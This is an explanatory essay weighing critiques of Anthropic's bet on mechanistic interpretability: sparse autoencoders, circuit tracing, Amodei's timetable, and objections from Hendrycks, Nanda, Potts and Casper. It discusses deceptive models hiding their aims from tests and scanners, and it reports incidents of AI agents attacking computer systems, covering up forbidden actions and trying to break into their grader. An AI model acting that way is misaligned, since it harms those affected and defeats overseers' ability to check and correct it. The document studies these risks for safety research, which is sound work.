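# Strategic critiques of Anthropic's bet on mechanistic interpretability for safety

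## Anthropic's case for interpretability and its timetable

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has made this research a central part of its safety strategy. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Critics, some of whom do interpretability research themselves, argue that it studies models at the wrong level of detail, has not beaten simpler methods and cannot give the assurance needed if an AI is deceptive. Some add that the research does more for the company's image than for safety.

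### Features and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers choose the network's general design and the text it learns from, and an automatic training process adjusts the numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer a question. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and helped found mechanistic interpretability, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built.

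While a model processes an input, it computes further numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations. A developer can record every one of them, so access is no obstacle. The difficulty is that they mean nothing to a human reader, who sees only long lists of figures. (One recent Anthropic tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, translates those lists directly into sentences.)

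Early work on image-recognition networks suggested that neural networks might be easy to interpret. Olah and others found single neurons, the network's basic computing units, that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels, and they could see that the car neuron drew on wheel neurons in earlier layers. Language models were harder to interpret. Some of their neurons had a clear meaning, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The accepted explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. If each concept is a direction in the space of activations, a space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those extra directions, though the concepts then interfere with one another a little. Researchers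 call a pattern of activations that stands for a recognisable concept a feature.

To pull the features apart again, Anthropic and other groups turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Take *x* to be the list of activations at one point in the model. The first half of the SAE computes from *x* a strength fᵢ(x) for every feature *i* in the dictionary, and sets any negative value to zero. The second half gives each feature a fixed direction dᵢ, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds everything up together with a constant *b*:

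x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training then looks for the dictionary that makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features. The formula doesn't reward features for making sense to people. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, and check afterwards by reading the passages on which each feature is active, or by having another AI model read them.

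The features often make sense. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, security holes in code, and lying and power-seeking. They warned against reading much into the last group, because a model can represent lying without itself lying. Researchers can also test a feature's effects. When Anthropic artificially strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Changing a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations is called steering.

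These features probably cover only a small part of what the model represents. Amodei says that over 30 million features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet and suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so by his figures the researchers had found about 3% at most. The true share was probably lower, because his 30 million seems to be the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had room for about 34 million features. About 65% of those were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left only about 12 million alive. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The researchers also found features for only about 60% of London's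 boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. A missing feature does not prove missing information, since the SAE can express one concept through several others (a feature for large cities that are not capitals plus one for New York State would pick out New York City). But rare concepts were more likely to lack a feature. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one dedicated to something that appears once in a billion tokens.

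To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how some features activate others, as well as which features the model has. They call a group of connected features that carries out a step of the computation a circuit. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

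To find out, they built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features drove which on the way to the answer. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. Because the diagram described the stand-in, the researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, taken from the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a real intermediate step, because a purely memorised sentence would contain no Texas to replace. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for labelling such diagrams automatically, reports that Arora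 and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

The example is also a success that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Why look inside

Amodei's argument for interpretability research starts from the risk of deception. Training might unintentionally produce a model that pursues its own aims and conceals them. Such a model would give testers the answers they hoped for, so passing their tests would show little. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be slightly useful, but no one would rely on it. The model's internals look more promising because they produce its answers. If the model is lying, its computation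 ought to differ in some way from when it is honest, even if the answers are identical.

Amodei wants to build on this to create a "brain scan" for AI. Developers would use it to check a model before release for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users prompt it to bypass its safeguards. The scan would also guide fixes and show whether they worked, much as a doctor might order an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei expects such checks to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, though he says he has other protections in mind as well.

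Perhaps the most careful part of the case is in a footnote to the essay, where Amodei proposes using interpretability as a "test set" for a model's aims. A test set is data that machine-learning engineers keep out of training, because a system's score on material it has trained on is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. Ordinary safety training rewards good behaviour, so it may also reward the mere appearance of good behaviour. A scan that has had no influence on training avoids this problem. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train a model to produce clean scans, since they might only teach it to hide its problems from the scanner. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often while adjusting a model, because each round of scanning and retraining passes a little information about the test into the training. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of the doctor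 who scans, treats and scans again, because a clean final scan becomes less reliable the more the developer has used scans to guide treatment.

The premise that a model's words are poor evidence has grown stronger since 2025. In his essay, Amodei conceded that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, only experiments that had coaxed models into it somewhat artificially. By December 2026, Lindsey (2026) was reporting for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers had also come to rely on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming a worse source of evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude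 models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. Only trials of interpretability tools can show whether a model's activations are better evidence than its words.

In 2025, after listing the features and circuits, Amodei asked "So what?" and conceded that even a complete set of them would not by itself reduce any risk. He wrote that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". As evidence of practical value, he could cite one early exercise, an audit in which some of the teams that found a deliberately planted flaw had made good use of interpretability tools. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that Anthropic had begun to use such techniques to check new models before release.

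### The dates

Amodei's essay describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of the models, and gives a timetable for each. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines that can work on their own and have the ability of Nobel Prize winners across many fields.

| Milestone | Amodei's wording in April 2025 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
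| "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | as soon as 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | by 2027 | 2027 |
| A full "MRI for AI" that works on very advanced models | within 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |

On these dates, the full tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems it is meant to check. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty. He worried that there might not be even five years to develop it, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

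"As soon as" gives an early possibility for powerful AI, while "within 5–10 years" is the period in which Amodei would bet strongly on the MRI succeeding, given the progress of early 2025, so the two dates are not directly comparable. Powerful AI could come later than the table shows, and the MRI sooner. Still, a safety plan has to cover the early possibility, and the forecast for powerful AI has not moved much later. In January 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei expected the country of geniuses within a year or two, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. In another 2026 essay he called it likely if the long-running trend in AI capabilities held for "only a year or two longer". That would still put powerful AI about two years ahead of the earliest date for the MRI.

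The 2027 goal appears to bridge this gap, and it is the only interpretability date near the arrival of powerful AI. But it is loosely worded, because the essay gives no detection rate for "reliably" and no list of problems for "most". A tool could find most problems and still miss the well-hidden deception that made outside tests inadequate. Read strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of 2026. Lindsey also writes that over the past year the team doing this work has shifted its main effort from fully understanding mechanisms to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

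Amodei argued that interpretability would be useful even if it were unfinished when powerful AI arrives, because each advance lets developers see somewhat more inside a model and diagnose its problems somewhat better. To speed up progress, he urged more people to work on it, writing that Google DeepMind and OpenAI should spend more on it and that academics could do much of the work without huge computing resources. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, but not to require them to use interpretability, because nobody could yet say what such a law should require.

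Amodei's remaining answer was to gain time through limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which he has long supported. He argued that well-enforced limits could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability right before going further. Even so short a delay, he thought, might decide whether the MRI essentially works when it is needed. By his own dates, though, if powerful AI came in 2027 and the democracies used the whole of a two-year lead, they would only reach 2029, a year before the earliest date for the full tool. The plan would work only if powerful AI arrives later, interpretability speeds up, or a partial tool is good enough.

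He also doubted that companies would slow down. In another footnote he compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He said truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. This made the plan somewhat circular, because the field needed time to mature, and its best hope of getting that time depended on what a mature field would find.

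In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Neither reason came from looking inside a model. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated his older argument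 that how well developers can look inside a model helps determine whether they lose control of it.

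## Hendrycks and Nanda on the limits of understanding a model

Two critiques followed in May 2025, the month after Amodei's essay. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that the field studies models at too fine a scale and should get less money. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group with a rival approach. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and once worked under Olah at Anthropic. He wanted the research to continue, but wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he did not expect it to give strong assurance that a model is honest.

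### Whether models are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in AI models, because these models resemble other complex systems. In such systems, huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and the whole has properties that no small group of parts has. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that single parts reveal little.

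That August, Christopher Potts of Stanford University responded to sceptics of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argued that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. "Designed and built" is a little generous, since nobody designs what a network learns. The ease of experiments is a better reason for optimism. Nanda told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that researchers can rerun a model with only one thing changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. One commenter on Nanda's post, who had worked in neuroscience, doubted that easier experiments would remove the basic problems that hold that field back.

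The comparison with weather shows that the level of analysis matters, but not which level is right for a neural network. Biologists, for example, have learned a great deal from genes and molecules. Mechanistic interpretability has also moved up a level. The "Texas" features in the Dallas example are patterns across many neurons, so researchers are no longer working neuron by neuron. As for the missing layers, a network may have backups for some of its parts. That would make experiments that remove one part at a time misleading, but it would not mean there are no parts to explain.

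Hendrycks and Hiscott's other theoretical argument is that a leading model is probably too complex to be captured by an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model far smaller. Much of a model's size comes from handling cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out these exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

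This is a good argument against summarising a whole model, but explaining one behaviour requires much less. Two sentences can say how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin without accounting for anything else the model knows. Even so, a complete account of one answer can be long. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact but is probably also following several rules of thumb, such as that the word "Jordan" makes "basketball" more likely and that basketball is a common answer anyway.

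The lost exceptions matter most when a developer wants to claim that a danger is absent. If researchers find a circuit that conceals a model's aims, and their interventions confirm it, they have learned something important even if they can't explain the rest of the model. If they find no such circuit, there may still be one in the part they can't explain.

### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott review five lines of work that caused excitement and then disappointed, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Two of their cases are less one-sided in the original papers.

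One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. The maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed, and Guided Backprop's looked much like the output of a program that only traces the edges in a picture. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the failure as if it applied to saliency maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the narrower result, reporting that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on modified versions of the test.

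Saliency maps are also weak evidence against the study of circuits, because they show which parts of an input mattered, not what the network did with them. The Chinchilla study is more relevant. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter, A to D, in a multiple-choice test once it has worked out which answer is correct. They traced most of the direct effect on the letter to 45 components, including 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text). When they copied these components' activations from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

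The researchers had more trouble working out what the components were responding to. They guessed that one group of heads looked for "the Nth item in a list", and built a simplified version of those heads to test this. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. When they replaced the letters A to D with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the explanation was partial. They also write that performance fell when the format changed "just slightly", which is true of the letters but not of the punctuation.

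They also call the study a months-long effort, and Lieberum and colleagues described such work as very labour intensive. The objection about labour has weakened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent investigates each component of a circuit and a language model then groups the components by function, although a researcher still has to supply the circuit. Automating the analysis won't by itself make a partial explanation complete.

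Potts thinks the critics overlook successes. For example, he says the discovery of induction heads, a type of circuit in language models, led to better designs for another kind of network. But he largely agrees with the critics on safety, where he says he has no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He also recommends that the field "diversify away from AI safety", which makes his essay a better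 defence of the science than of Anthropic's reason for funding it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to scale the work down rather than end it, and they want anyone planning for AI safety to assume it will not work out. They think attention should follow results, not the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The record up to May 2025 supports their advice not to depend on the method. It is weaker evidence that the method will never work, and Potts notes that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

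### Representation engineering

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns spread across many neurons without first explaining the parts that produce them. This is a programme of Hendrycks's own group. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which lists Hendrycks as last author, sets out the method.

To study honesty, for example, researchers run a model on the same material twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and record the activations each time. They subtract one set from the other and find the direction *w* along which the differences vary most. For a new input with activations *h*, the product *h · w* gives a rough score for honesty. To steer the model, they replace *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength of the change. They can do all this without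 knowing how the model computes *w*. With methods of this kind, Zou and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

This approach also looks inside the model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott do not reject Amodei's premise that internal evidence could be valuable. They keep his comparison with an MRI, pointing out that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They disagree with him about the level of analysis. The boundary between the two approaches is blurred, though. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) counts steering with sparse autoencoder features as representation engineering.

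The argument about lost exceptions also applies here. A single direction for honesty compresses the model's behaviour even more than a circuit diagram does, and it may miss unusual kinds of lying. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they never promised a complete explanation, but an incomplete explanation can't rule out a danger either.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of techniques on two small Google models, using 500 concepts for each test. Simple methods did best at detecting concepts. One such method takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. For steering, an ordinary written prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute part of the poor steering result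 to bad labels. When they chose and labelled features using forum posts that users had tagged by topic, steering came close to the results of further training, though it still trailed prompting. Prompting is an odd standard for safety, because a deceptive model may not obey an instruction to be honest.

Representation engineering is not yet dependable either. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that on some datasets steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way for nearly half of the examples. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering's success depends on whether the model represents the behaviour as a single direction in its activations. Wehner and colleagues, who reviewed more than 130 papers, were more positive and concluded that representation engineering tends to control models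 better than prompting or further training does. They still listed reliability and performance on unfamiliar inputs among the things that must improve before it is usable in practice. Representation engineering is therefore a reasonable choice for detection that needs little compute, but it doesn't supply the assurance that critics find missing in the study of circuits.

### Nanda's doubts about certainty

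Nanda once had the larger ambition himself. Early in his career he worked out, from the weights of a small network, how it did a form of clock arithmetic, and found that it had invented an unexpectedly elegant method. He hoped that researchers might eventually understand everything important in a model. By 2025 he had given this up, describing the change to 80,000 Hours as one from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. (His team turned to more practical work that year, as Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained.)

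His post addresses the argument from deception that Amodei and others make for looking inside models. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and does not apply the same standard to interpretability. He gives six reasons why he would not be comfortable relying on interpretability:

- The tools miss features and misread some of those they find.
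- Researchers have no ground truth, meaning no independent record of what a model is really computing, so they can't easily measure their progress.
- Alongside its tidy structure, a model seems to have a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but isn't sure.
- It is very hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Nanda thinks researchers can solve this, but probably with help from language models that make errors of their own.
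- A clever enough model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of the trouble with ground truth. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked for directions to the tower, the model described a train journey to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the stored fact. But later work found that if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also said Rome. The edit had apparently added a very strong signal on top of the old fact, though the first results fitted both explanations.

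A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from that part and leave out the rest, including any deception in it. Another commenter replied that explanations had so far accounted for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda was not sure that even 99.9% would be safe, since many pieces that each make sense might combine into something unexpected, but his main worry was whether anyone could reach that level.

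He is equally doubtful about the alternatives, including representation engineering. He thinks no current approach, whether it studies a model's internals or its behaviour, offers high reliability against an AI much smarter than people. High reliability, he suggests, might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He told one commenter that he would be shocked if probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

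### What a clean scan is worth

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how hard it is to prove a negative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and a scan catches 80% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive. The scan catches 80 and passes the other 20, together with all 900 honest ones. A model with a clean scan therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of being deceptive, or about 2.2%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the scan and *c* is the share of deceptive models that it catches, the chance after a clean scan is

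p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

This scan would arguably meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems. An alarm would be conclusive, and a clean result would cut the risk by more than three quarters. But to bring the risk after a clean result down to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive models, and nobody can measure such a rate without knowing which models are deceptive. Developers could build deceptive models on purpose and count how many the scan finds. To be 95% confident of that rate, they would need the scan to catch all of about 330 such models, and the result might not apply to a model that became deceptive by accident and was better at hiding it.

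Nanda's answer is to use several imperfect checks. Probes need so little compute that a company can run them on every request, and an alarm from a probe can trigger a slower check that needs more. Researchers can use other interpretability tools to audit a model before release or to find out why it did something strange, and then confirm their suspicions by other means. An interpretability check can be useful without being more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as the two tend to miss different unsafe models.

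| Checks passed, each missing 20% | Deceptive models that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two that always miss the same models | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two independent | 4% | 0.4% |
| Three independent | 0.8% | 0.09% |

Three mediocre checks would get below 0.1%, but only if they were independent. A model that is good at concealment might defeat all of them for the same reason, and then the extra checks would add little. Developers can't easily measure independence, because they would need to know which models every check had missed.

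Nanda values interpretability as one layer among several and opposes massive cuts to investment in it, which puts him at odds with Hendrycks and Hiscott. He is closer to Amodei than the title of his post suggests. He first wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading Amodei's essay more closely, he found that it does not explicitly say this, so he corrected the post and admitted that he had once believed the claim. They still disagree about how far the method can go, because Amodei would bet on a full "MRI for AI" and Nanda expects a useful tool that continues to miss things.

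Nanda makes a large exception to his forecast for research done by huge numbers of highly capable AI systems, because he says he can't reason well about what would happen then. They might find breakthroughs, or inspect every feature in a model one by one, which no human team could do. He thinks this could well happen before AI greatly surpasses people. Even then, he would probably prioritize having those systems help supervise and control other AIs.

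## Casper on practical usefulness and the charge of safety-washing

Nanda values interpretability for what it adds to other imperfect checks. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools as engineers judge any other tool, by whether they do a real job at least as well as the alternatives. He set out this standard in 2023 in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts that he continued in 2024. When he applied the standard to Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he began to wonder whether the research served the company's reputation more than safety.

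### A standard for useful tools

Casper argued that interpretability featured in almost every plan for making AI safe, yet engineers working on real problems hardly used it. He thought the field's standard of proof was too low, because researchers too often formed a story about what a network was doing from a result and stopped there without testing it. He proposed harder tests, in which someone who understands a network should be able to predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs, control it through well-chosen edits, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.

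Casper complained that researchers picked flattering examples. In 2017, for instance, Olah and colleagues promoted feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The published images were easy to describe, but Casper found that typical ones from another network were much less clear. Borowski and colleagues tested the method in 2020 by asking people to predict how neurons would respond. People did better with ordinary images from the dataset than with generated ones. A commenter objected that generated images can reveal which aspect of a picture a neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the two kinds of image work well together, but he still wanted researchers to rely less on intuition and do more testing.

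He also objected to toy problems. Much of the research explained how small networks solve tasks that a person could solve with a short program, which makes the right explanation easy to guess. People use neural networks because they can't write such programs for harder tasks, so a dangerous flaw in an advanced system is unlikely to be that simple. The explanations also took a lot of expert labour, and Casper argued that automating the search for them was the only mechanistic work the safety field should prioritise. Another commenter thought this demanded too much, since it would be enough for human labour to grow much more slowly than the network.

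Starting with simple cases is normal in science, and Casper did not want exploratory work to stop. His complaint is strongest where researchers ask for support on grounds of safety, because then the distance between a toy problem and a dangerous model matters to whoever is paying. In October 2024 he set out five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification, in which researchers assert an interpretation because the results seem to fit it.
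2. Basic science, in which they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations, in which they do a useful type of task, but on a small problem or one chosen to suit the tool.
4. Useful engineering, in which they show that the tool does a useful task better than other machine-learning methods, or does one that other methods can't.
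5. Net safety benefit, in which they show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps developers build more powerful AI.

A streetlight demonstration is named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Casper put Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration in the third tier. He thought more highly of work in the same tier by Marks and colleagues (2024), who used sparse autoencoders to find and reduce a gender bias in a small model. This was a toy problem because the bias was already known. But their method didn't need examples labelled to separate gender from what the model was supposed to judge, which is useful because someone looking for a flaw may not know in advance what to label.

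Casper had one example for the fourth tier, which he placed near the bottom. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and taught them to skilled human players, who found them useful. Potts had also suggested a fine-tuning method that grew out of interpretability experiments, but Casper thought the research had inspired the method without supplying any specific insight into a mechanism. He thought nothing had reached the fifth tier.

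Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that anything one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he thought, ordinary prompting would probably have played a larger part than interpretability. Like Casper, he saw a double standard. Researchers had recently found text that broke the safeguards of leading models without looking inside them, and he suspected that the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability had produced the same result. In a later review of his post, Segerie said he had probably been wrong that interpretability might do more harm than good by speeding up AI progress. He also said that calling the use of interpretability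 to audit deception "out of reach" was slightly too strong, and admitted that the success of SAEs had surprised him. He was less confident in his central claim but kept it, because he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, by Templeton and colleagues, appeared on 21 May, and he scored his predictions the same day.

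| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature seem to belong together | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model through SAE features, beating standard low-cost methods | 20% | No |
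| Show that a model forced to work through its SAE loses abilities the SAE never saw in training, and that simpler forms of compression do this less well | 20% | No |
| Find and remove a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, competitively with screening the data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new flaw that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Detect abnormal inputs by their high reconstruction error, beating an ordinary autoencoder | 15% | No |
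| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to the paper doing it. The total is therefore the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

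That score is weak evidence of a disappointing paper. If the ten outcomes were independent, the variance of the number of successes would be

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≈ 1.04

which gives a standard deviation of about 1.02, so a shortfall of 0.74 is well within chance. On Casper's own numbers there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven items would happen. The outcomes probably aren't independent, as he acknowledged about a later set of predictions. If success on one item makes success on others more likely, the shortfall is even less surprising.

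The items that failed make a better argument. By Casper's account, earlier papers had already done all three of the things that Anthropic's paper did. The other seven were his examples of what might show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. Four of them named a rival method to beat, and two required the SAE to work on flaws or edits that the researchers hadn't chosen to suit it. (For the remaining one, on training against disturbances, he named no rival.)

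In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues did compare an SAE feature with a direction built by simple subtraction from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature. This kind of method later beat SAEs at detecting concepts in *AxBench*, but here the researchers couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model as intended, even where the SAE feature worked. This gives SAEs an advantage when examples are scarce, but the researchers wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage was compelling in practice.

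Some readers thought Casper was asking one paper to do too much. It was meant to test whether SAEs worked on a large commercial model, and a commenter pointed out that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. When Casper made eight more predictions in October 2024, about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that a good result on any one of them would probably become a separate paper. He recommended predictions with dates. Casper thought this was a good point and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

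Someone had already set up a market to test this on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" on 2 June. This adds only a little to Casper's case, because three items were already done and a "yes" required five of the seven hard ones within a year. The market's creator also presumed that these had not happened, and briefly invited anyone to argue otherwise.

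Casper was fairly hopeful by late 2024. Nanda had opened a prediction market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought its 63% probability was too low. Nanda has since agreed, in the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, that SAEs don't seem to work especially well relative to simple baselines.

### The charge of safety-washing

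Casper's response to the paper, *EIS XIII* (2024), praised its "brilliant experiments" and then discussed how Anthropic presented them. Casper voiced a suspicion, writing that he was "starting to wonder" how far safety-washing explained the interpretability team's agenda. Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when its main effect is on reputation, funding or policy.

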